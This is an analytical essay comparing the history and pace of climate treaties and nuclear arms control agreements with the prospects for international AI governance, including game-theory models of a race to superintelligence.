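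The US failure to ratify Kyoto delayed the protocol by roughly two and a half years. The protocol needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The US accounted for about 36% of those emissions and Russia for about 17%, so without the US the protocol could not enter into force unless Russia joined. The UN Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* shows that the EU and Japan ratified in mid-2002 and Russia in November 2004. If the US had ratified alongside the EU, the protocol would have entered into force in autumn 2002.

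Kyoto took seven years to enter into force mostly because governments had adopted it without its detailed rules. The UNFCCC's timeline shows that talks on the rules broke down in The Hague in November 2000 and that governments finished them in Marrakesh a year later. The Paris Agreement had a similar threshold for entering into force, 55 countries with 55% of global emissions, and met it in under ten months. It asked much less of the countries that ratified it, and the US president could join without a Senate vote. Its detailed rules also came later. Governments finished most of them in 2018 and were still negotiating those on carbon markets in July 2021.

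Oil, coal and car companies funded the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against Kyoto in the 1990s, and oil-exporting states resisted strong texts inside the talks. Their opposition is well documented, but it is much harder to say how many years it added. Even if lobbyists changed the minds of forty senators, the 95–0 Senate vote would have gone the same way without the lobbying, though lobbyists may also have shaped the public debate behind it. More recently, the Australian climate scientist Bill Hare has accused US diplomats of trying to make other countries pull back (Borenstein, 2026, *UN projections say world is losing ground*, Associated Press).

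Governments have never agreed on how the climate conferences should vote, so they still work from draft rules of procedure and take decisions by consensus. This gives small countries a veto they wouldn't otherwise have. In Copenhagen, a handful of governments objected to the accord, and the conference could only "take note" of it. A majority vote might have adopted the accord, but would not have made it a treaty. Large emitters can stay out of an agreement under any procedure, because even a treaty adopted by vote doesn't bind a country that refuses to ratify it.

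Copenhagen supplied much of the design for the Paris Agreement, though a simple count of attempts would record it as a failure. Countries made their own pledges under the Copenhagen Accord, and the Paris Agreement kept that approach and added common rules for reporting.

### What the agreements changed

Emissions kept rising throughout. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reports that greenhouse gas emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, a period that takes in every negotiation described above, and by 0.8% a year since 2016. These figures come from Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the agency's latest annual assessment. If the earlier rate had continued after Paris, emissions in 2025 would have been about 5 billion tonnes higher than the actual 58.4 billion. (Both totals convert other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.)

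Projected warming has also fallen. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projected warming by 2100 under the policies of the time was roughly 3 to 3.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The latest projection is 2.8°C under current policies, or 2.6°C if countries fulfil every national pledge. This is real progress, but both figures are still far above the agreement's aim of staying well below 2°C.

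Not all of this can be credited to the treaties, because cheaper clean energy explains a large part of it. The cost of solar electricity fell by more than 80% between 2010 and 2020, and much of that fall came before the Paris Agreement. UNEP says that solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015 (reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026). It also finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but those are national policies, and some governments would have adopted them anyway for cleaner air, energy security or a share of a growing industry. China accounts for half of the emissions that renewable energy and electric vehicles avoid worldwide, though it never had a binding target under Kyoto.

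The American withdrawal from Paris removed a promise from the total of national pledges but has had no visible effect yet on what countries are expected to do. Borenstein reports that projected warming based on those pledges rose by about 0.1°C this year, which UNEP attributes to the withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions. Projected warming based on current policies did not change. US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, but the Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, attributes that year's jump in coal use to expensive gas and cold weather and expects US emissions to fall in 2026.

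The case for the treaties is that they changed what governments prepare and publish. Countries must submit a new target every five years. About 180 arrived in Paris with one, and many of them would probably not have written it without the conference. These targets may have encouraged investors and made it easier for ministers to pass climate laws at home. My guess is that the treaties contributed modestly to the slowdown and that technology and national policy did more. The review by Poirier and Hoffman found no measurable effect from environmental treaties overall, but a modest effect would be easy to miss.

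### The position in late 2026

Fossil carbon dioxide emissions are on course to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). The researchers attribute the fall to the growth of solar and wind power and to the conflict in Iran, which reduced oil use. They do not think clean energy is growing fast enough yet for a lasting decline. Emissions from deforestation, peat fires and other land use rose, so total carbon dioxide emissions will reach 43.3 billion tonnes, the highest figure for any year (Katz-Rosene, *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*, 2026).

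UNEP estimates that if countries fulfil their pledges, the world will warm by another 1.2°C, to 2.6°C above pre-industrial levels, which puts current warming at about 1.4°C. UNEP considers it unavoidable that warming will pass 1.5°C, the lower of the two limits in the Paris Agreement. Even in its most favourable scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then falls. That would require a 45% cut in emissions between 2025 and 2035, while current pledges add up to a cut of between 11% and 15%.

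Membership of the Paris Agreement is still nearly universal, at 194 of the Framework Convention's 198 parties, according to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*. The US is the main exception. It first left in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021, according to 21st Century Chronicle, and the United Nations notice *United States of America* (2025) dates its second exit to 27 January 2026. A president can join the agreement without the Senate, which makes it quick to leave as well as to join. A month after the second exit, the US gave notice that it would also leave the Framework Convention, which no other country has announced. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations notice *United States of America* (2026).

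Rejoining the Framework Convention may be harder. A lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity thinks it would be nearly impossible to win the support of two-thirds of the Senate. But the campaign group, which considers the withdrawal unlawful, also argues that the next president could reverse it.

In November 2026, the 31st annual climate conference, in Antalya, Turkey, became the longest yet and ended without its main text. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a proposed "Antalya pact" that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Many developing countries were also dissatisfied with the finance. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU and say that many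 developing countries would have accepted the text despite its faults. Both accounts show the old division between rich and developing countries, and how the consensus rule lets any determined group block a decision. Simon Stiell, who heads the UN climate secretariat, spoke afterwards of "scope to improve, modernise and reform" the process. Governments in Antalya also discussed how the conferences should take decisions, but they could not reach consensus, so the item goes on next year's agenda.

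## Whether AI shares what made climate agreement slow

"The Tragedy of AI Governance", by the law professor Simon Chesterman, makes a case for expecting AI governance to be as slow as climate governance. Published by the legal site Just Security, it gives three reasons why governments have produced many AI principles but few rules: power over the technology has moved to private companies, most states worry that strict rules would send innovation elsewhere, and governments are bad at solving collective problems, a failure "epitomized by the climate crisis". The tragedy in the title is that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and those most interested in regulating it have the least leverage.

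Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that governments will probably do worse on AI than on climate change. They still find it hard to act on climate change, even though it moves slowly and scientists largely agree about it. AI moves fast, there is no consensus about it, and governments are even less willing to coordinate on it.

Expert disagreement is unlikely to speed up any negotiation, so the inference from climate to AI seems right on that point. It is weaker on how fast the problem develops, since governments may have put off climate action partly because warming is slow. Chesterman also writes that a few firms in a few countries control the computing power and models behind advanced AI. That seems easier to govern than the world's power stations and cars. The table covers each cause separately.

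| Feature | Climate change | Advanced AI | AI agreement should be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US ratification | Two-thirds of the Senate | The same | About as slow |
| Who should act first | Rich against developing countries | The leader against those catching up | About as slow |
| Decisive parties | A few large emitters, but 198 members | The US, China and a few companies | Faster |
| Cost of restraint | Replacing energy systems already in use | Giving up expected wealth and power | Slower, unless the limit is narrow |
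| Who bears the harm | Mostly other countries and later generations | The developer too, if it loses control | Faster, if leaders believe in the danger |
| Visibility | Public measurements | Evidence largely inside companies | Slower |
| Expert agreement | Strong | Weak | Slower |
| Industry power | Companies lobby governments | Companies also make the main decisions | Slower |
| Growth of the hazard | Decades | Possibly years | Unclear, with less time to reach it |

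The first two rows deserve the most weight, since the Senate and the dispute over who should act first probably did the most to delay climate agreement. As with the Paris Agreement, a president might join an AI agreement without the Senate, and the next president could then leave it. American AI policy already changes with the president. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order that made developers of powerful models share safety details with the government (Grey and Segerie, 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum*). According to Chesterman, the Trump administration also declined to enforce the controls on exporting model weights that its predecessor had adopted in January 2025.

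The dispute over who should act first takes a different form with AI, because no country has a century of accumulated AI harm to answer for. A country that is behind is more likely to object that a limit would lock in the leader's advantage. Something like the division between rich and poor countries also exists. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred had joined none. That would matter a great deal for a universal treaty but much less for a deal between the US and China.

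### Fewer parties and a bigger prize

*Notes from the other existential risk*, by a writer with a career in climate advocacy, contrasts climate's billions of emitters with the "handful of frontier labs and a dozen or two states that matter" for AI. Grey and Segerie argue instead that AI involves more diverse actors than climate. Both could be right, because few organisations can build the most advanced systems but many more can copy or adapt them later. An agreement among a few parties might therefore work only while building those systems remains expensive.

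Having few parties is also less of an advantage than it looks, because the number of parties was probably not the main reason the climate talks were slow. AI negotiations would involve fewer parties but would still face the rivalry between the US and China.

Agreement on AI is probably harder because restraint would mean giving up more. *Notes from the other existential risk* says that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. AI's promised benefits, however, are huge, and its developers actively pursue them. Investors have bet hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and the chip maker Nvidia alone is worth over $5 trillion, according to Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Cheap solar power gradually made coal less costly to give up, but AI has no obvious substitute.

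A ban only on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field, would cost less than a broader limit on AI because it would not restrict existing products. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because military and civilian uses are so hard to separate, but they are optimistic about controls on superintelligence alone.

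The best reason to expect faster agreement on AI is that developers could be harmed by their own systems. A country that burns coal passes most of the damage on to others, while one that loses control of a superintelligent system suffers along with everyone else, so it has a selfish reason to be careful. But this applies only to some AI risks, since a country that gains a military advantage from AI harms its rivals and not itself.

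### A danger that is hard to see

Leaders will be cautious out of self-interest only if they believe in the danger. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, points out that people can measure climate change with thermometers, satellites and ice cores. But much of the evidence about AI is inside companies, and the worst predicted harms have not happened. Chesterman considers the absence of such harms perhaps the greatest flaw in his own proposal for an AI agency modelled on the nuclear one, because governments negotiated the original while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still being felt.

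Public concern about AI is growing. Dahlgren reports in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in September 2025, up from 37% in 2021. But the public and experts worry about different things. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% named job losses as a concern and 27% named AI systems escaping control, the least common answer. Public pressure could therefore produce rules on employment or children's safety well before any limit on advanced systems.

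Experts disagree far more about AI than about climate change. Grey and Segerie cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put the risk of human extinction within a century at 14.4% on average. They also list individual estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, which range from below 0.01% to 99.9%. The history of climate agreements suggests that consensus helps but isn't enough, since the longest delay came while the science was becoming firmer.

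Not knowing where the danger begins may matter more than disagreement about its size. If countries knew that a certain temperature would bring catastrophe, each large emitter would want to help stay below it as long as the others did. But *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* discusses work by Barrett and Dannenberg, who showed that the incentive to free-ride returns when nobody knows where the threshold is. Related experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggest that the uncertainty may have to shrink to between 10% and 30% of the threshold's value, or 0.2 to 0.6 degrees for a threshold at 2°C. AI researchers have neither a range that narrow nor an agreed scale on which to place the point where people lose control.

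A visible disaster might speed up AI governance. Besides Chernobyl and the financial crisis, Chatham House cites the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017, which it credits with strengthening national cyber authorities and clarifying what governments consider unacceptable online. *Notes from the other existential risk* lists crises that changed much less, including Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the floods in Pakistan in 2022. Drawing on the writer Roman Krznaric, it argues that rapid change needs a movement and ready-made ideas as well as a crisis. AI governance has plenty of ideas but no broad movement yet.

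### Companies and the pace of the technology

Fossil fuel companies lobbied against climate agreements, and governments could write rules for power stations without the companies' help, but AI companies hold much of the expertise that regulators need. In 2014, universities released most machine learning models. By 2022, Chesterman writes, companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. When UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, they committed to bringing their own digital laws into line with international law, but only "called on" companies to respect it.

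Some AI companies have asked for regulation, which oil companies rarely did in the 1990s. Chesterman finds that AI companies tend to accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals. Governments also still have considerable power over them. The US restricts exports of advanced chips, and China's purge of its technology companies between 2020 and 2023 wiped trillions of dollars off their share value. Chesterman doubts that Washington would accept such losses, so industry power is probably a greater obstacle to regulation in the US than in China.

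The speed of AI development could make agreement easier or harder. Resources calls AI "climate change on steroids", because the greatest climate risks lie decades or centuries away while some experts expect AI catastrophes within several years. Leaders who expect a disaster while they are in office have more reason to act than those who agreed to emissions targets that their successors would have to meet. But it is harder to write rules for a fast-moving technology. EU legislators, for example, had to add generative AI to the AI Act in a hurry after ChatGPT appeared. Governments might well begin talks on AI sooner than they did on climate but find it harder to conclude them.

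### Using the climate experience

People who work on climate governance have complained that AI safety ignores what they learned over three decades about delay and early choices that become hard to reverse. A sympathetic reader with a climate background objected that parallels between climate and AI make one more pessimistic without showing what to do differently, which is a fair criticism of most of them. One reply proposed to make capability thresholds legally binding before companies can release a system, to penalize leaving an agreement, and to work through climate groups' existing political contacts.

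The first two proposals involve trade-offs. Climate campaigners had a threshold in the 1.5°C limit, and *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that it turned into an imaginary cliff edge. When 2024 became the first full year above it, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. The US faced no penalty for leaving the Paris Agreement, but an AI agreement that penalized withdrawal would probably take longer to negotiate.

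China's change of position on climate is the most useful lesson for forecasting. China contributed to the collapse of the Copenhagen talks in 2009, but by 2014 it was helping the US prepare for the Paris Agreement, and it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. A forecaster who treated China's 2009 position as permanent would have been badly wrong within five years, and forecasters could make the same mistake about countries' current positions on AI.

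### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt

*Why AGI is not like climate change*, a blog post by act65 (2025), uses game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, to make a different argument against the climate comparison. It claims that cooperation on climate becomes more attractive with time, while cooperation on artificial general intelligence (AGI) does not. If so, even the slow pace of climate agreements is too optimistic a forecast for AI governance.

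The argument uses two standard games. In each, two countries choose whether to cooperate, and the numbers rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with country A's ranking first. In the short run, act65 treats climate as a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | B cuts emissions | B pollutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cuts emissions | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A pollutes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Country A does better by polluting whatever B does, since it gets 4 rather than 3 if B cuts emissions, and 2 rather than 1 if B pollutes. The same is true of B, so both pollute and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had cut emissions.

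In the long run, act65 thinks climate turns into a Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together:

| | B cuts emissions | B pollutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cuts emissions | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A pollutes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by cutting emissions if B does too, and by polluting only if B pollutes. Neither country gains by cheating on a partner that cooperates, so each needs confidence that the other will cooperate. On this account, the game changes because damage accumulates, polluting brings less benefit, and countries that meet repeatedly can punish defectors.

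For AGI, act65 keeps the rankings from the first table. An AI lead doesn't shrink with use and may compound. The first country to succeed might lock in its victory, and rivals can't easily see each other's progress. act65 also ranks the outcomes for humanity, and finds it significant that each developer could still gain by abandoning the outcome best for everyone. But that is true of any Prisoner's Dilemma, including the short-run climate game.

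The evidence that climate has become a Stag Hunt is poor. *The Strategic Dynamics of the Anthropocene* (Banihashemi, Storm and Barfuss, 2026) modelled two blocs of emitters that learn from experience, and fitted different games to global carbon dioxide emissions from 1850 to 2022. A Prisoner's Dilemma between unequal blocs was off by about 0.9 billion tonnes in a typical year, and the Stag Hunt by 1.5 billion. However, the model keeps the payoffs fixed, so it could easily miss a change in the last decade. It also counts all growth in emissions as growing defection, when much of it was industrialisation.

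Free-riding may not explain why climate agreement was slow. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2020) found weak evidence for it and blamed conflict within countries over who wins and loses from climate policy. *Comment* (Kennard and Schnakenberg, 2023) contested that argument. If Aklin and Mildenberger are right, forecasters should focus more on political fights over AI within the US and China than on how the two governments respond to each other.

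The contrast over reversibility is also overstated. act65 describes climate cooperation as a series of small, reversible decisions, but Banihashemi and colleagues note that even 1.5 to 2°C of warming may trigger changes that later emissions cuts cannot undo. Accumulating damage also doesn't by itself stop a country from gaining by polluting, because most of the extra damage still falls on others. Cheap solar power probably did more to change that incentive.

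A larger weakness is that act65 assumes the payoffs. DeCanio and Fremstad (2013), in *Game theory and climate diplomacy*, examined all 144 two-player games in which each side strictly ranks the outcomes and found 25 that might describe climate negotiations. Which one applies depends partly on what governments believe, and the same is true for AI. Katzke and Futerman treat the race to superintelligence as a Stag Hunt, with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table appears to swap the 2 and the 0.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will. If the rankings in act65's Stag Hunt were real payoffs, the threshold would be 50%.

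Cooperation is also easier to sustain if AI development is a series of rounds rather than a single contest. Suppose two countries cooperate until one defects, and never cooperate again. If the rankings in the first table are treated as payoffs, a defector gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting if the chance of another round is always at least 50%. AI companies have so far advanced through a long series of models, which gives governments repeated chances to respond, but those chances stop helping once a single move could win the whole contest.

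### If racers expect to lose control

act65 offers a way out of the dilemma. The prize for racing is real only if the winner can control what it builds, and racing makes that less likely. A country that expected to lose control would rank racing alone near the bottom, and the game would start to look like a Stag Hunt.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, made this precise. (Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.) In their model, two states either pause or race, and a racer gains speed but has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. They count a safe victory as worth 1 and measure the cost of losing control, C, against it. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

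- If C is below about 1.6, both states race, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, they face a Stag Hunt.
- If C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

The model looks encouraging because human extinction would surely be more than nine times as bad as victory would be good, but this result depends on the model tying the speed gained by racing to the risk taken. If leaders thought they could get the same head start with only a 1% chance of losing control, racing against a rival that had paused would remain attractive until C reached about 38. Expert disagreement about the risk therefore matters a great deal, because leaders who want to race can pick the lower estimates.

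Even leaders who accept a high estimate of the risk might race. Katzke and Futerman imagine a US government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US doesn't. If the government considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Avoiding a race therefore requires each government to fear the technology more than its rival, and to believe that the rival feels the same.

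The concern about time is justified, although the claim that AI is a permanent Prisoner's Dilemma is not. After failing at Copenhagen, climate negotiators could try again six years later with much the same problem. AI negotiators might not get a second attempt if one country had meanwhile taken a decisive lead or lost control of a system. Using climate as a guide therefore probably overestimates both how many governments must agree and how long they have. Climate is better evidence about a universal AI treaty, which would need the US Senate's approval and face many of the same divisions, than about a narrow agreement between the US and China.

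## How long nuclear agreements took, for weapons and for power

People who cite nuclear agreements as a slow precedent usually mean those on weapons, but nuclear power has a different history. Governments licensed power stations almost from the beginning, but they had no international treaty on reactor safety until 1994. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is part of both histories because it promotes civilian uses of nuclear technology and inspects facilities to check that nobody diverts material to bombs.

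### The record for weapons

The times in the table run from the opening of talks, except those for the Baruch Plan and the IAEA, which run from the day the US proposed each one to the UN. The Baruch Plan would have put the most dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. SALT I limited American and Soviet missiles and missile defences, and New START limited American and Russian long-range weapons.

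| Agreement | Start | Signature or approval | Entry into force | Years to signature | Further years to entry into force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baruch Plan | 14 June 1946 | None | – | – | – |
| IAEA Statute | 8 December 1953 | 23 October 1956 | 29 July 1957 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | May 1955 | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | about 3 | 1.7 |
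| SALT I | 17 November 1969 | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | January 1994 | 24 September 1996 | Not in force | 2.7 | 30 so far |
| New START | May 2009 | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Five of the six negotiations that produced a text took about three years or less, much like the climate talks. But the superpowers took a long time to accept any limit at all. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) calls the partial test ban the first agreement negotiated to regulate the US–Soviet nuclear competition, and the two governments signed it eighteen years after Hiroshima. The number of bombs had already grown from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

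Historians disagree about whether the IAEA was created quickly or slowly, because they count from different events. The University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* counts from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953 and calls finishing in four years an "incredible feat" for a world split into two blocs. Goldschmidt (1977), in *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, counts more than ten years from the first proposals for international control. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, admire the agency and want something like it for AI, but write that "we cannot wait 12 years" for a control regime.

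The Non-Proliferation Treaty has several possible starting dates too. According to *The NPT at 50* (Kimball, 2018), Ireland first proposed a UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in October 1958, almost ten years before the treaty was signed. The General Assembly called for negotiations in December 1961. The US and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, and the treaty was signed ten months later. Much of the delay came from an American plan for a nuclear fleet shared among NATO members. The Soviet Union feared that this would give West Germany a say over nuclear weapons, and the talks moved quickly only after the US dropped the plan. So for at least thirteen of the 23 years between Hiroshima and the treaty, no government had formally proposed it.

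New START, which looks like the most encouraging precedent for fast agreement on AI, was quick partly because its negotiators could reuse definitions and inspection methods from START I, the 1991 treaty that had taken nine years. Diplomats finished the text of the Comprehensive Test Ban in under three years, but it can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and the US Senate voted it down in 1999. The test ban therefore counts as fast if timed to signature, but after thirty years it has still not entered into force.

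### Why the first plan failed

In 1946 American officials seriously considered giving up the bomb. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, took advice from a panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In March the committee proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. The authority would spread its plants among countries, so that no state would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed. The US would hand over its bombs at the end of a staged process.

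Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the years from 1944 to 1951, explain how such a radical idea became official policy. People expected the next major war to destroy whole cities. The last war had discredited ordinary politics, and governments were already founding new international bodies, including the UN. The scientists who had built the bomb also campaigned for international control, and the public listened to them. The physicist Niels Bohr had raised the idea with Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, before anyone had tested a nuclear weapon.

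The opportunity for an agreement was much shorter than the seven years that Zaidi and Dafoe cover. By their account, the American government had given up whatever hope it had by the middle of 1946, and both sides then negotiated mainly for propaganda. That left less than a year after Hiroshima to reach an agreement, and most of it had passed before the US had a detailed plan to present.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN on 14 June, had made it harder for Moscow to accept. He wanted certain punishment for violators, with no veto in the Security Council, and an early survey of Soviet uranium. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban and destroy all nuclear weapons, then consider how to check compliance. Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained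 that the US was asking the Soviet Union to show its only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, before deciding whether to go on playing.

Neither government changed its position over the next six months. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the debate as one "in name only" and dates the vote to 31 December 1946. Ten countries voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so its abstention was enough to defeat it.

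Zaidi and Dafoe think that the Baruch Plan failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own, and that better policymaking would probably not have saved it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown it where to bomb the Soviet programme. Stalin had committed himself after August 1945 to building a bomb. Many American officials saw no hurry, because they expected to keep their monopoly for years. In 1949 an American intelligence report predicted a Soviet bomb by mid-1953 and gave 1950 as the earliest possible date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

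Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They would rather learn from its details than from the fact that it failed. That is sensible, but the failure is still relevant to forecasts that count from a moment of alarm. It's hard to think of a clearer risk awareness moment, in Guest's sense, than Hiroshima, and it made extreme measures possible for only about a year.

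### What changed by the 1960s

One explanation for the later agreements is that the superpowers had become equally vulnerable. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The superpowers had no such common interest in 1946, when the US wanted to protect its monopoly and the Soviet Union wanted to catch up.

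That fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT I well, but it doesn't explain the IAEA. The agency's statute entered into force in July 1957, a few weeks before the Soviet Union first successfully tested a missile that could reach the US.

The proposals had also become far more modest. Eisenhower offered to share civilian technology through an agency that would inspect only what states agreed to submit. Röhrlich, who has written a history of the agency, points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. She also thinks Eisenhower had less high-minded aims, such as drawing public attention away from the military uses of nuclear energy and shaping the new order to America's advantage.

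The test ban shows most clearly how a smaller demand can end a deadlock. Other countries could detect atmospheric tests from outside the testing state, but underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. A full ban therefore required on-site inspections, and in early 1963 the two sides were still arguing over whether to allow three a year or seven. They dropped underground tests from the treaty. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a State Department history, negotiators then settled the text in ten days, from 15 to 25 July 1963, after eight years of talks. The treaty left the superpowers free to test underground, and they did so for decades.

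But a narrower ban had been on offer for years. Eisenhower proposed banning only atmospheric tests in 1959, and the US and Britain offered a draft of a partial ban in August 1962. Moscow rejected both. The Cuban missile crisis came two months after the second refusal, and the treaty followed nine months later. The crisis probably brought about the agreement, but it could hardly have done so that quickly if seven years of talks had not already shown where the two sides disagreed.

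Another shock had helped to start those talks. In March 1954 an American test at Bikini atoll exploded with almost twice the predicted force, and the fallout made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill. The National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* links the effort to stop testing to growing public alarm about fallout. It attributes the eight years needed to reach a treaty to technical problems with verification, deep differences over security and the ups and downs of the Cold War. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing voluntarily in late 1958, without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. If that pause counts as the finish, the interval was three and a half years, though the pause lasted less than three.

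### Slow, or successful?

The best reason to call the record a success is that only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than most experts of the early 1960s thought likely. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, describes in Asterisk the secret study behind this warning. In it, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Two of the eight had them by then. India tested in 1974, and South Africa later built a few weapons but dismantled them.

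It is less clear how much of this the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved. Robichaud compares the early treaty to "a white picket fence", because it worked more as a signal than as a barrier. Only 46 states belonged when it entered into force in 1970. France and China stayed out until 1992, and several countries with active weapons programmes also stayed out for many years. The treaty was due to lapse after 25 years unless its members extended it. Its inspectors looked only at sites that governments had declared, which let Iraq run a secret programme while it was a member.

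Governments strengthened the Non-Proliferation Treaty in response to setbacks. India's 1974 nuclear test led exporting countries to draw up common rules on what they would sell. The discovery of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War led the IAEA to adopt stricter inspections in May 1997, almost 29 years after the treaty opened for signature. These inspections still apply only in the 140 states that have accepted them. If we count from Hiroshima until the treaty had strong inspections, the process took nearly 52 years, and the argument from slow precedents looks stronger than its supporters usually claim.

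Yet the spread of weapons had slowed long before 1997. Robichaud thinks most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it. American and Soviet security guarantees reduced their need for one, and the threat of sanctions or attack made pursuing one riskier. He thinks a growing norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered even more. The treaty contributed to that norm, but it's hard to say how much. Sweden, one of McNamara's eight, wound down its weapons research in the 1960s and signed in 1968. The treaty may have helped it stop, or it may have signed because it had already decided to stop.

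A sceptic could reply that the forecasts were bad, so it was easy to do better than they predicted. Many of them assumed that countries able to build the bomb would build it. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country physically able to build it had yet resisted the temptation. Only three countries had nuclear weapons at the time of his analysis, so he had little evidence. If the assumption was wrong from the start, proliferation might have stayed low with a weaker treaty or with none. The warnings may also have helped prevent what they predicted, because Kennedy's government acted on them.

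Backovsky and Bryson call the IAEA and the non-proliferation regime among the most successful examples of governing a new technology internationally. That seems right about the spread of weapons to new countries, but it is much too generous about the arsenals of countries that already had them. Agreement came most easily where the most powerful states gave up the least. The US and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended, according to Robichaud.

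Nuclear weapons also spread slowly. After the United States tested its first bomb in 1945, the next countries tested theirs in 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so the treaty of 1968 could still prevent most of the spread that people feared. If twenty countries had been able to build weapons by 1955, the same treaty in 1968 would count as a failure.

### Arms control in late 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the US and Russia with no limit on their long-range weapons for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026) noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. They also mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. But when the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the old limits, and Washington wanted a better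 agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin said that talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

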